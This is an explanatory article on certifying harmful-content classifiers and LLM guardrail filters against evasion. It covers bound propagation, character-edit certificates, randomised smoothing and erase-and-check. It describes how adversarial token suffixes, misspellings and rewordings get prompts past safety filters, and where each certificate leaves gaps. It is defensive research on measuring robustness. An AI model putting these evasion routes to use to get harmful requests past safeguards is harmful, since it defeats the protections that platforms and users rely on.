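# Provable robustness of harmful-content classifiers and the disclosure of their flaws

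## What does a harmful-content classifier do, and what would count as proof that it is robust?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that scores text or images for illegal, hateful or otherwise harmful content. Websites use classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and AI companies use them to screen what people type into a language model and what the model writes back. People who want to get prohibited material through have a reason to look for versions of it that the classifier misses. Developers mostly respond by testing many such versions and fixing the failures they find. Some researchers go further and try to prove mathematically that no version within a stated range of changes will get past the classifier.

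### The programs and where they run

The best-known classifier for toxic comments is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text sent by publishers and platforms. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in language research, computational social science and the evaluation of language models. The shutdown will therefore leave a good deal of published work without the tool it used to measure toxicity.

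OpenAI runs a comparable service. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which was trained to judge text separately on five categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) points out that, besides moderating social media, such classifiers filter the data customers use to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train it further for their own purposes.

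A guardrail classifier screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use the term for both rule-based filters and trained ones such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The distinction between guardrail classifiers and ordinary moderation is loose, since one program can do both.

An image-matching system compares a new picture with known illegal images instead of judging what the picture shows. It computes a perceptual hash of the picture, a short code designed so that similar-looking images get similar codes, and compares that code with the codes of the known images. Unlike a text classifier, which flags high scores, it flags a picture whose code is a small distance from one on the list. Platforms and file-hosting services use image matching mainly against child sexual abuse material that someone has already identified.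 Operators can also block known web addresses, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes for the search provider behind its products.

### Two kinds of error

A text classifier typically gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold, τ, above which the system flags the input as harmful. A false positive is a harmless input that scores above τ, and a false negative is a harmful input that scores at or below τ. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags.

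Harmful inputs are rare, which makes these numbers behave oddly. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate 100,000 prompts contain 40 harmful ones. Suppose, with invented figures for everything else, that a classifier performs as follows at two thresholds:

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 36 | 24 |
| Harmful prompts missed (false negatives) | 4 | 16 |
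| Harmless prompts flagged (false positives) | 200 | 16 |
| Precision | 15% | 60% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Raising the threshold gets rid of most false alarms but quadruples the number of harmful prompts that slip through. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this tradeoff. It is 99.80% in the left column and 99.97% in the right, and a program that flagged nothing would reach 99.96%, so a reader would learn very little from an accuracy figure alone. This matters for public reporting because the European Commission includes the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the things that services must disclose under the EU's Digital Services Act.

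The threshold also affects how errors are distributed across social groups. Achara and Chhabra used 0.5 for all four commercial services they compared, then tried 0.7, and found that the choice could make the treatment of different groups either more or less equal. If the threshold is low enough, the classifier flags everything, and the claim that no harmful post will get past it is true but useless. A guarantee of robustness therefore needs to come with a false-positive rate.

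### Evasion, and what the attacker can see

Evasion means changing harmful content so that the classifier scores it as harmless while people still understand it. Experiments can easily overlook whether the harmful meaning survives the change. Achara and Chhabra had a language model reword comments and sent the new versions to the four services. On a set of political comments from Reddit, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before. When the two researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, they found that the rewording had made 16 of them harmless. Some of the changed verdicts were therefore correct, but too few to explain the whole drop. The test used an older version of OpenAI's model, so the result is a poor guide to how the service performs now.

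In those experiments, the researchers had black-box access, meaning they could only send queries and see answers. Someone with white-box access can see the classifier's internal workings, including its architecture and the numerical parameters it learned in training. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, their survey of provable robustness, that research in the field mainly assumes a white-box attacker, the strongest kind. A proof that no input in a region gets past the classifier holds even against an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier. Access starts to matter when the proof fails or the attacker uses inputs outside the region.

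### The statement to prove

Write f(x) for the score that the classifier gives to input x, and R for a set of inputs that all ought to count as harmful. R might contain every version of one post in which a writer has replaced up to two words by listed synonyms. Kezins and colleagues put the problem in one line:

for every x in R, f(x) > τ.

The specification consists of the region R and the output required throughout it. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's decision stays the same across R, and a counterexample is a point in R where the score is τ or lower. Equivalently, one can find the lowest score in R and check whether it is above τ. For classifiers that choose among several classes, Li and colleagues express the same idea as a minimum margin, which is the smallest difference in R between the correct class's score and a rival class's score. This margin must be positive for every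 rival.

The programs that attempt such proofs, called verifiers, usually search for violations. They receive a description of a violation ("x is in R and f(x) ≤ τ") and look for an input that satisfies it. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that a violation exists. UNSAT, the result a developer wants, means that none does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) follows this convention. Other papers use "true", but they differ on what it means. In *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2025), it means that an input with the specified output exists, so for a query about violations, "true" means that there is a violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses "true" to mean that the classifier has the desired property.

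Suppose the lowest score in R is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, so the property holds. Finding the exact minimum can take far too long, so many verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number the score cannot fall below. One common method is bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer. A lower bound of 0.55 would complete the proof because it is above the threshold. If the bound is 0.41, the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the property holds.

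A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. The one in the example is sound but incomplete. Li and colleagues explain that complete verification is NP-complete, and that the worst-case running time of every complete method they survey grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods give looser figures and return "unknown" more often.

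Soundness is essential in a verifier. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues report awarded 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deducted 150 for a wrong one. When two verifiers disagreed, the organisers required a working counterexample from the one that reported a violation. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, while an UNSAT answer has no equally quick check. Szász and colleagues point out that existing proofs treat the network as an ideal mathematical function, but a deployed network runs on hardware that rounds its numbers.

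A guarantee can be probabilistic in two different ways. In the survey by Li and colleagues, a deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample nearby, and a probabilistic one avoids this error with a high probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%. Randomised smoothing is probabilistic in this sense because it classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a statistical guarantee from the vote. The uncertainty is about whether the procedure has made a mistake. Kezins and colleagues also issue a different kind of certificate, which gives the probability that a harmful input drawn from a statistical model of such inputs scores above τ. A value of 90% means that the other 10% of modelled harmful inputs would get through, even if the calculation were perfect.

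Researchers summarise results on a test set with certified accuracy, the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies. If a classifier correctly flags 900 of 1,000 harmful posts and the verifier certifies 620 of those, ordinary accuracy is 90% and certified accuracy is 62%. If testers then find evasions within the stated regions for 150 of the other 280 correctly flagged posts, the share of all posts on which the classifier withstands every change in the region is between 62% and 75%, with 130 posts undecided. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the same number from opposite sides.

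### What proof adds to testing

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail so that its owner can learn how it fails. Kezins and colleagues object that this can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed. Szász and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for adversarial inputs that labels a classifier "robust" whenever it finds none. By the definitions above, this procedure is complete because it passes every robust classifier, but it is unsound because it also passes every flawed classifier whose flaw the search missed.

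It is hard to prove a classifier robust by testing more inputs, because even one sentence can have too many versions to check. If each word of a 20-word sentence has four acceptable substitutes, there are 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion, possible versions. A machine that tested a million of them per second would need three years, whereas a certificate covers them all at once.

A proof covers only the changes it specifies, so a classifier proven robust to two changed words may still fail when an attacker changes three. Red teams can try any attack, and they can test the complete system that people use. Verifiers are far from being able to do that, at least for language. Of the 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition, only one concerns text. It consists of two networks with about 4,000 parameters each, which take 30 numbers as input and sort sentences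 into two classes, while the networks in the image benchmarks have up to 138 million parameters. The sentences come from medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human, so the text benchmark doesn't include hate speech.

### Why language is harder than images

Neural network verification was developed on images, where there is a natural region to use. For an image x*, this region is the ε-ball, the set of points reached by changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε. Casadio and colleagues observe that every point in the ball is itself an image. If ε is small enough, a person will see no difference between these images and x*, so the label of x* is correct for the whole ball and nobody has to judge meaning to assign it.

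Text has no equivalent because it is discrete, and no word lies a tenth of the way from one word to another. Counting changed words does not help much either, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Markov and colleagues add that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their rules but may be acceptable in fiction, even though the words are identical. They also report that there is no widely agreed way to categorize undesired content. So someone has to decide which sentences belong in R, and people will dispute the decision.

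The usual workaround is to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and to define the region in that space. The mathematics then works as it does for images. But most points in the space correspond to no sentence, and an embedding can't be converted back into text. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Because of it, a verifier may prove a region safe that contains hardly any real sentences, or report a counterexample that matches no sentence. They found that small ε-balls were easier to verify than large ones but captured fewer unseen sentences of the same class. Regions built from actual rewordings were easier to verify and also captured more unseen sentences. But rewording can change a sentence's meaning. A language model asked to rephrase a question about whether the other party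 is human produced one about whether it enjoys conversation. If the embedding of that sentence had fallen inside a verified region, the certificate would have guaranteed that the classifier misclassified it.

### When the proof fails

A failed proof is also useful when the verifier returns SAT, which means that the classifier goes wrong somewhere in a known region. Many verifiers also supply the exact point. The developer can use this information to repair the classifier, and an outside auditor can use it to check the developer's claims, but someone else can use it to try to get prohibited content past the classifier. Whether publication helps the developer and auditor more than the evader depends on how easily the finding can be turned into working evasion and on whether the developer hears of it first.

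## Can a text classifier be certified against changed words and letters?

Researchers can certify small text classifiers against small changes to a post. They can't test every changed version, so they compute limits on the classifier's score that hold for all of them. The proof is more useful when these limits are close to the scores the classifier can actually produce, and when the proof covers the changes people make to evade the classifier.

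### From lists to limits

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, different sequences of 20 tokens. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these are gibberish that no one would post, but replacing words only with synonyms can still produce trillions of versions of one sentence.

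Bound propagation works without the list. Take a very simple classifier that adds up a contribution from each word plus a fixed number, the bias, and flags the text if the total is above 0. Suppose an attacker may replace two of the words by synonyms. The options for the first word contribute between 0.8 and 1.4, those for the second between 0.2 and 0.9, and the bias is −0.7. The lowest possible total is

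0.8 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The total therefore stays positive for every combination, so the classifier flags them all. If each word has ten options, this one sum covers 100 combinations. With ten such words, it would cover ten billion, and the verifier would only have to add eleven numbers.

A real network repeats this kind of step many times. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. To get the lower limit of the output, the verifier uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the verifier applies it to both limits. This version of the method is called interval bound propagation.

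For text, the verifier first has to turn the permitted words into ranges. The network represents each word by an embedding, so the verifier takes the smallest and largest value of each number in the embeddings of the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains all the synonyms and also many points that belong to no word. The box is only useful if the list of synonyms is short. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that if an attacker may put any character in any position, the box contains every possible text of the same length, and the verifier can prove nothing about it.

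### Why the limits loosen

Interval arithmetic treats every quantity as if it varied independently. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the highest possible x from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, which gives the range [−1, 1]. This happens constantly in networks, because one word affects many units in a layer and the next layer adds and subtracts those units' values. The error grows through further layers. In a deep network, the final range can be so wide that the verifier returns "unknown" for a robust classifier.

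A zonotope records where the variation came from. It describes a set of points by a centre and a number of directions, each multiplied by its own variable β between −1 and 1. The number x above becomes 0.5 + 0.5β. Subtracting it from itself gives 0, since the two β terms cancel. For x − 0.5x, interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1], while the zonotope gives 0.25 + 0.25β, which has the correct range of [0, 0.5].

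Zonotopes are exact for the steps that multiply and add, but not for a ReLU. Suppose its input is β, somewhere between −1 and 1. The output follows a bent line, which a zonotope can't represent, so the verifier encloses the bend in a slanted strip:

0.25 + 0.5β + 0.25β′.

The new variable β′ represents the uncertainty the strip introduces. The true output lies in [0, 1], but the strip allows [−0.5, 1], so the bounds are somewhat loose again. Every bend that the verifier cannot resolve adds another such variable. The method is sound because the strip always contains the true output, but a proof may fail simply because the strips are too wide.

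### A certificate for toxicity detection

Chen and colleagues used zonotopes to certify a toxic-comment classifier. Their main idea was to shape the embedding before attempting the proof, so that a small region around a toxic word would contain the words an attacker might use instead.

The researchers took toxic terms from a public list of bad words and trained the embedding to place related terms close together and unrelated ones far apart. They measured the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any single number. In the paper's examples, training reduced the distance between related toxic terms from 0.05–0.22 to 0.001–0.004, while unrelated pairs ended up roughly 0.06 to 0.30 apart. The researchers then froze the embedding and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on comments labeled neutral, offensive or hate speech, counting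 the last two as toxic.

The verifier checked whether the classification could change if all the words in a sentence moved at once, each within a ball of radius ε around its starting point. It found the largest provable radius, ε_max, by binary search, trying a larger radius when the proof succeeded and a smaller one when it failed.

A provable radius is not very informative unless one knows which words fall within it. For each common toxic term, the researchers therefore found the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding and measured the distance to the farthest. The largest of these distances, δ, was 0.0045. A sentence is certified if δ ≤ ε_max, and the score Ψ is the share of sentences that are certified.

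The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reports 91% test accuracy and a Ψ of 75% (15 of 20 sentences) for a model with three transformer blocks. The provable radii ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0084. The required radius was 0.0045, and one of the five failures reached 0.0043. Even if the 20 sentences were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about nine tenths. The sentences also came from the training data, where one would expect a model to do well.

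A revised version from February 2026 reports a worse Ψ of 50%, measured on 50 sentences, although test accuracy rose to 95%. The text is inconsistent about whether the sentences came from the training data or the test data. The 50% figure is the better one to quote because it comes from a larger sample, though the experiment is still small.

Neither figure measures exactly the share of toxic posts that are safe from evasion. Half of the 20 sentences in the first version were non-toxic, and proving that a harmless comment will still be classified as harmless does not prevent evasion. Ψ also counts predictions that stay the same even if they were wrong to begin with.

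The paper's other experiment tests whether models that predict if a person earns more than $50,000 keep the same prediction when gendered words change. The verifier proved this for all 20 sentences with an eight-block model, but for only four with a ten-block model, although both were 88% accurate. The deeper model may be more sensitive to gendered words, or its bounds may be looser. An incomplete verifier can't distinguish between these explanations.

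### What is inside the ball

Chen and colleagues' training method narrows the embedding gap, the shortage of real sentences in verified regions, by moving real tokens into those regions. If a sentence contains two toxic words and each has 50 neighbours within the verified radius, the region includes at least 51 × 51 = 2,601 token sequences, though these may not be the sequences that matter.

The paper prints all 50 neighbours of one common insult. The nearest is the padding token, which only fills unused positions. Another 26 are word fragments, and six are punctuation marks or other symbols. The list also includes "shy", "pack", "pick" and "mother". Only about seven entries are complete vulgar words. Some of the fragments belong there, since the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits unusual spellings of swear words into pieces. But the researchers inspected the list by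 hand and concluded that most of the neighbours are related to toxicity, which seems generous. In another example, a racial slur lies close to a vulgar word for a body part, though the two words have different meanings.

Because of these neighbours, a mathematically correct certificate can guarantee a result that a moderator would not want. "Pack" is 0.0029 from the insult, well inside the required radius, and distance is the same in both directions. If the verifier certifies a neutral sentence containing "pack", it therefore also proves that the classifier will label the sentence neutral after someone replaces "pack" with the insult. The paper's selected toxic terms also include "gay", which is 0.0033 from a vulgar insult. If the verifier certifies a toxic sentence containing that insult, the classifier will also flag the sentence with "gay" in its place, even where the new sentence is harmless.

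Deliberate misspelling is a more realistic test, and Chen and colleagues present their method as a defence against it. The misspellings in their examples lie within the radius, but the embedding was trained on a list of such terms, so a new misspelling might fall outside it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to curate these lists and adapt them over time. A new spelling may also break into more tokens than the original word. If the transformer reads those tokens one by one, the altered sentence is longer than the original and falls outside a region with one ball per position, which contains only sequences of the original length.

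It would be more convincing to collect rewordings that people actually use, check that they keep the original meaning, and measure how many fall inside the certified region, much as Casadio and colleagues did with unseen sentences of other kinds. A high Ψ on a region that passed this test would be good evidence of protection. Without the test, Ψ mostly measures how stable the classifier is near its own embeddings.

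### Inserted, deleted and replaced characters

One can avoid the embedding gap by defining the region on the text itself. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Harm" and "charms" are two apart. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify that the classifier keeps its answer for every text within distance k of the original:

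score of the correct class − highest other score > 0, for every text at distance k or less.

Every member of this region is a real string of characters, but it may not mean the same as the original. Interval methods are hard to apply to this region because insertions and deletions change the length of the text, and interval bound propagation assumes a fixed length.

The researchers instead calculate a limit, G, on how much one edit can change the margin between the two scores. Then k edits can change it by at most k × G. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, so no two edits can change the classifier's answer, but three might. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If there are several rival classes, it is the smallest of the values calculated for each.

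To find G, the researchers compute a similar limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. The layers inside the network handle sequences of vectors instead of characters, so the method needs an extended edit distance, in which replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. The product is a valid limit but usually higher than necessary, because it assumes that every layer's worst case can happen at the same time.

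Ordinary training produces networks for which G is far too large. On film-review sentences, one normally trained network was 87.2% accurate, but its G was about 129 and the method could not certify any sentences. The researchers therefore divide the output of every layer by that layer's limit, which keeps G at or below 1. With this change, 7.2% of sentences were certified against one edit, but accuracy fell to 66.6%. They also tried adding a penalty on G during training. The strongest penalty gave 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 55.7% on both.

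The main experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer, which looks for patterns in short stretches of characters. For each data set, the table shows the variant with the highest certified accuracy at two edits.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, one edit | Certified, one edit | Survived attack, two edits | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
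| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News (50 texts only) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The exact figures come from enumeration, which means checking every possible version of a text. This is practical for one edit. An AG-News text has at most 85,686 versions at that distance, and checking them took about 29 seconds per text on average. The proof was faster, at about a hundredth of a second, but it certified only 38.80%, so developers who can wait get a better answer from enumeration. With two edits, the number of versions runs into the billions and enumeration is no longer practical. The true AG-News figure at two edits lies between 13.93% and 46.47%.

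Short texts were harder to certify. Certified texts averaged 259 characters on AG-News and 127 on SST-2, while uncertified texts averaged 228 and 98. The researchers suggest this is because one character matters more to the meaning of a short text. If the pattern carries over to social media, the method will work worst on brief posts. None of the four data sets concerns toxicity or hate speech.

A related method covers replaced words. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both the slope of a network's output (how fast it changes when an input number changes) and its curvature (how fast the slope changes). They apply this to convolutional networks and to LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and carry a memory forward. Each word may change to any of its nearest neighbours in the embedding, so the choice of neighbours matters here too. For one input number that moves by δ, with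 slope limit M and curvature limit T, their lower bound on the new output is

f(x) − M|δ| − ½T|δ|².

They penalise M and T during training and report 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo data set, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that controls only the slope. If penalising curvature helps, it must do so by producing a network that is easier to certify, because the formula itself can't explain the gain. M already limits the slope everywhere, so f(x) − M|δ| is a valid lower bound, and subtracting a further term only weakens it.

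### Certificates from a vote

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of a post, without using the network's internals. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier.

Suppose the program masks each word with probability p, replacing it by a blank, and an attacker has changed r words. With probability p^r, the blanks cover all the changed words. The masked copies of the original and the altered post are then identical, and the classifier must treat them alike. The share of "harmful" votes can therefore fall by no more than 1 − p^r:

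share after the change ≥ share before − (1 − p^r).

Suppose the program randomly masks 90% of the words in each of 1,000 copies of a text, and the classifier labels 930 of the copies harmful. Allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 0.90. If an attacker changes four words, the probability that all four are masked is about 0.656, so the share labeled harmful is still at least 0.90 − (1 − 0.656) = 0.556, which is a majority. With five changed words, the bound drops to 0.49 and there is no certificate. The certificate covers any replacement words, so the defender needs no list of synonyms.

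Deleting words instead of masking them extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions, because the remaining words close up and their original positions no longer matter. With the numbers above, the guarantee covers up to four edits of any kind. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues that gives probabilistic guarantees for Levenshtein distance, and a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that handles synonyms, insertions, deletions and reordered words. A defender who worries only about harmless text added around a harmful message can use a more specialised guarantee.

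The third option is to replace words at random with their synonyms. The more the synonym lists of the old and new words overlap, the more often copies of the original and altered posts match. If the lists are equally long and share 80% of their entries, 0.8 takes the place of p. The same vote then gives 0.90 − (1 − 0.64) = 0.54 for two changed words, and no certificate for three. The copies remain readable, which helps the classifier, but the guarantee covers only replacements from lists that the defender knows. Bouri and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic.

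Masking can hide the words a classifier needs, which is a particularly serious problem for harmful content. By the formula above, a majority vote can certify even one changed word only if the program hides more than half of the text. If it hides 90%, each copy of a 20-word post shows two words on average. This may be enough to recognise a news story about sport, where many words point to the topic. But if a post is hateful because of one slur, nine out of ten copies won't contain the slur, and the vote will probably be "harmless" even if no attacker has changed the post. Good certified accuracy on news topics is therefore weak evidence that masking will work on hate speech.

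### How large a model, and how many edits?

The toxicity model of Chen and colleagues represents each token with only eight numbers. It has a vocabulary table of about 244,000 entries, followed by three tiny transformer blocks. The researchers left out BERT, a Google language model from 2018, because they considered it too large to verify. Some researchers reduce the problem by defining the region in the network's last layer, where much less computation remains, although this changes what is proved.

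Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that neither their own method for character edits nor the earlier interval method they compare it with covers transformers. A tokeniser groups characters before they reach the network, so a proof of this kind would have to limit how much an edit can change that grouping. Transformers also have no overall limit G on how sharply their output can change. On small convolutional networks, their method certifies from under 2% to about 75% of texts against two character edits, depending on the data.

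Smoothing works with transformers of any size because it needs only the classifier's outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by randomly substituting words, and tests it on film reviews, news topics and school mathematics problems. Its experiments used 1,000 altered copies of each input. A platform screening a million posts a day this way would have to run its model a billion times a day, so it would probably have to reserve the method for a small share of posts or occasional audits.

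## Can a guarantee cover only the harmful class?

Spammers try to make a filter accept spam, but they have no reason to make it reject ordinary mail. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that hate speech removal, malware detection and fraud detection are one-sided in the same way, while most researchers working on certificates try to protect every class. A guarantee that covers only harmful inputs can take less computation and can sometimes be much stronger.

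The condition that Kezins and colleagues use, f(x) > τ for every x in R, is already one-sided if R contains only harmful inputs. The developer then has to report both the share of harmful inputs that carry a certificate and the ordinary accuracy on harmless inputs, because a classifier that flags everything would have a certificate for every harmful input. A one-sided guarantee also doesn't protect a harmless post that someone else wants removed, but that person usually can't edit the post.

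### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a one-sided guarantee for language models, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted a version of the paper in 2024. They consider a user who takes a harmful request and adds tokens, often gibberish, to get it past the safeguards. Their method, erase-and-check, wraps around any existing classifier, which serves as the base filter. For tokens added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

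1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens to protect against.
2. Run the base filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these texts, and pass it only if the filter passed them all.

Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens and someone adds five. The filter may pass the 17-token text, but erasing the five added tokens leaves the original request. The program doesn't need to know where the addition starts, because it tries every possible starting point up to the limit.

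The proof is equally short. Call the harmful prompt P and the addition α, with at most d tokens. One of the remainders of P + α is exactly P. If the base filter flags P, erase-and-check must therefore flag P + α, whatever tokens α contains. This holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for the average over a set of prompts:

share of altered prompts flagged ≥ share of unaltered prompts that the base filter flags.

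If the filter is randomized, the same argument applies to the probability that it flags P. A developer can therefore measure certified accuracy by testing the base filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks. This accuracy doesn't depend on d, although the running time does.

The one-sided rule in step 4 needs only one flag, which makes the guarantee much stronger than a majority vote would. With d = 20, the program checks 21 texts, so a majority is 11. If someone adds 11 tokens, 11 of the texts contain some of them, and the filter might pass all 11. A majority vote can therefore guarantee protection against at most ten added tokens, and only if the filter still flags the harmful request with up to ten of its own tokens erased.

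### The measured results

Kumar and colleagues tested two base filters on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2, a language model from Meta that they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they trained on 400 of the requests and 400 safe prompts, flagged all 120 held-out requests. By the proof, 92% and 100% are also the certified accuracies. The guarantee matters in practice, because an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past DistilBERT when the researchers used it without erasures.

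DistilBERT caught all 120 harmful requests it was tested on, but it could still miss others. If the 120 were a random sample, a miss rate of up to about 2.5% would be plausible. They also came from the same collection as the training examples, so requests from elsewhere could well be harder to catch.

No proof covers safe prompts, so the researchers had to measure how often erase-and-check passes them. With an erase length of 20, it passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But if harmful prompts are as rare as the self-harm content that Markov and colleagues counted, a 3% false-positive rate would produce about 75 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. An operator could not simply block everything that such a system flags.

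### What the extra checks cost

The guarantee requires the program to erase every combination of tokens that someone could have added. At the end of a prompt there are few combinations. If the additions can form a block anywhere in the text, or lie scattered through it, there are many more. For a prompt that arrives with 50 tokens, the number of checks is:

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens added | Checks |
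|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered | 3 | 20,876 |
| Scattered | 6 | 18,260,636 |

The third figure is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600, the number of ways to erase none, one, two or three of 50 tokens. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, a 2025 proposal for a different kind of filter, criticises erase-and-check because the computation it needs grows exponentially. This is true for scattered tokens, but for tokens added at the end, the computation grows only in proportion to d.

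Harmless prompts take the longest because the program can stop at the first flag but must complete every check before it passes a prompt. With DistilBERT on one high-end graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per harmless prompt when checking for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Their prompts were much shorter than 50 tokens.

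A faster version of the method checks only a random selection of the remainders. In the test, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts by checking 30% of the remainders. This version has no certificate, because it may skip the one remainder that the guarantee depends on.

### Why so few safe prompts were flagged

Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If every check went wrong independently 1% of the time, 21 checks would flag

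1 − 0.99^21 = 19%

of safe prompts. With 20,876 checks, practically no prompt would pass. To keep false alarms at 3% with that many independent checks, the filter could be wrong only about once in 700,000.

The measured rate was far below 19%, which seems mainly due to the filters and the test prompts. The checks are not independent, because the remainders of one prompt are similar and a filter that passes one will usually pass the next. Kumar and colleagues also prepared both filters for incomplete text by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe and telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or too short.

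The prompts were also short. The safe ones averaged about 14 tokens, so an erase length of 20 was enough to delete most of them entirely, and the program often had fewer than 21 meaningful texts to check. In the test of blocks erased anywhere, the running time was 0.28 seconds for blocks of up to ten tokens and 0.30 seconds for both 20 and 30, probably because few prompts had longer blocks to erase.

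The safe prompts were easy as well. The researchers had ChatGPT write them, and the examples ask about Marie Curie, solar energy and Halloween traditions. No part of these questions looks harmful, but "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" contains "How do I shoot a", and questions from doctors, crime reporters or content moderators contain phrases that look much worse. The 97% and 98% figures probably overstate how well the method would work for these users.

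### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee requires the original harmful prompt to appear intact in the altered one. If someone rewords the request, no erasure can restore the original, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent harmful prompts outside its guarantee and found an average attack success rate of 13.16% with the defence and 13.33% without it. This doesn't contradict the proof, but the certified 92% doesn't indicate how well the method handles such prompts.

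The theorem also gives no guarantee for a harmful prompt that the base filter misses. Llama 2 missed 8% of AdvBench, whose requests are mostly single sentences that name the crime outright, such as one for a video tutorial on committing fraud. A filter that recognises these may miss requests that depend on context or specialist knowledge. If it missed more of them, its certified accuracy on such requests would fall by the same amount.

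Added words can also make a harmful text harmless. Suppose a moderator copies a hateful post and adds, "Does this break our rules?" Erase-and-check removes the question, finds the post on its own and flags the message. The certificate guarantees this whenever the filter recognises the post, because the specification treats every short addition as irrelevant to the meaning. This matters more as d grows. A defender could check every possible beginning of a prompt and get a guarantee against additions of any length. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that this guarantee can mislead, since even a short addition may change what a request means.

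### Later certificates for prompts

Erase-and-check was an early result, and most of the certificates that followed in 2025 and 2026 use randomised smoothing. Chen, Wei and colleagues certify safety detectors against replaced tokens, which erase-and-check can't handle. Their guarantee still covers only harmful prompts. They flag a prompt if about 46 in a million altered copies look harmful, rather than requiring a majority. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on 50 AdvBench prompts. The researchers estimated that these prompts would stay harmful through any 2.12 replacements on average, so a much larger guarantee would have covered texts that were no longer harmful.

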